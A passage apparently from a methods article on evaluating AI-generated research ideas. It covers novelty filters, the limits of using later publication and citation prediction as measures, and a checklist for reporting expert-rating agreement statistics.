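A version of the novelty filter from Si and colleagues' idea-writing program rejected all 380 disguised papers, so it would have looked perfect in a test that used only those. But it also rejected 96% of the ideas that researchers later published. The team's own method, which compares each claim in a proposal with earlier claims, caught 367 of the disguised papers and rejected only 1.5% of the later-published ideas.

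Later publication is still an imperfect measure of novelty. A language model decided whether a later paper contained the same contribution. An original idea that nobody pursued gets no credit. The method also takes months, because the later papers must appear first. Carrying out the ideas gives more direct evidence of whether they work, but it took about 100 hours per idea in Si and colleagues' follow-up.

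*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* measures the impact of proposals with a model that predicts which of two would attract more citations. The model's prediction is another judgement about the text, and it needs validation as much as an expert's score does.

### What to report

A study of expert ratings should give readers enough to recalculate its agreement figures:

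- The full table of scores before any discussion, with an anonymous code for each rater. The printed scores for the ideas about differential equations were enough to show that the paper had mislabelled its ICCs.
- Raw agreement for each criterion, both exact and within one point. Liu and colleagues give both for the research ideas in *Navigating Ideation Space*.
- A coefficient that suits the scale and the design, with its weights and a 95% interval. The interval should treat related texts as a group. For Wang and colleagues, resampling whole topics instead of single pairs widened the intervals by 11% to 27%. If one label dominates, readers also need the agreement on the rare label, because AC1 can stay high without it.
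- The reliability of a single rater and of the panel's average, with the number of raters. *Navigating Ideation Space* compares an automatic method's correlation of 0.37 with the experts' average to the agreement between pairs of experts. The fairer comparison is with the 0.33 or so that a single expert would reach against such an average.
- The treatment of ties, missing scores and dropped texts or criteria. Han and Kim follow a published checklist that covers ties and abstentions, along with the scale and the level at which the researchers averaged the scores.
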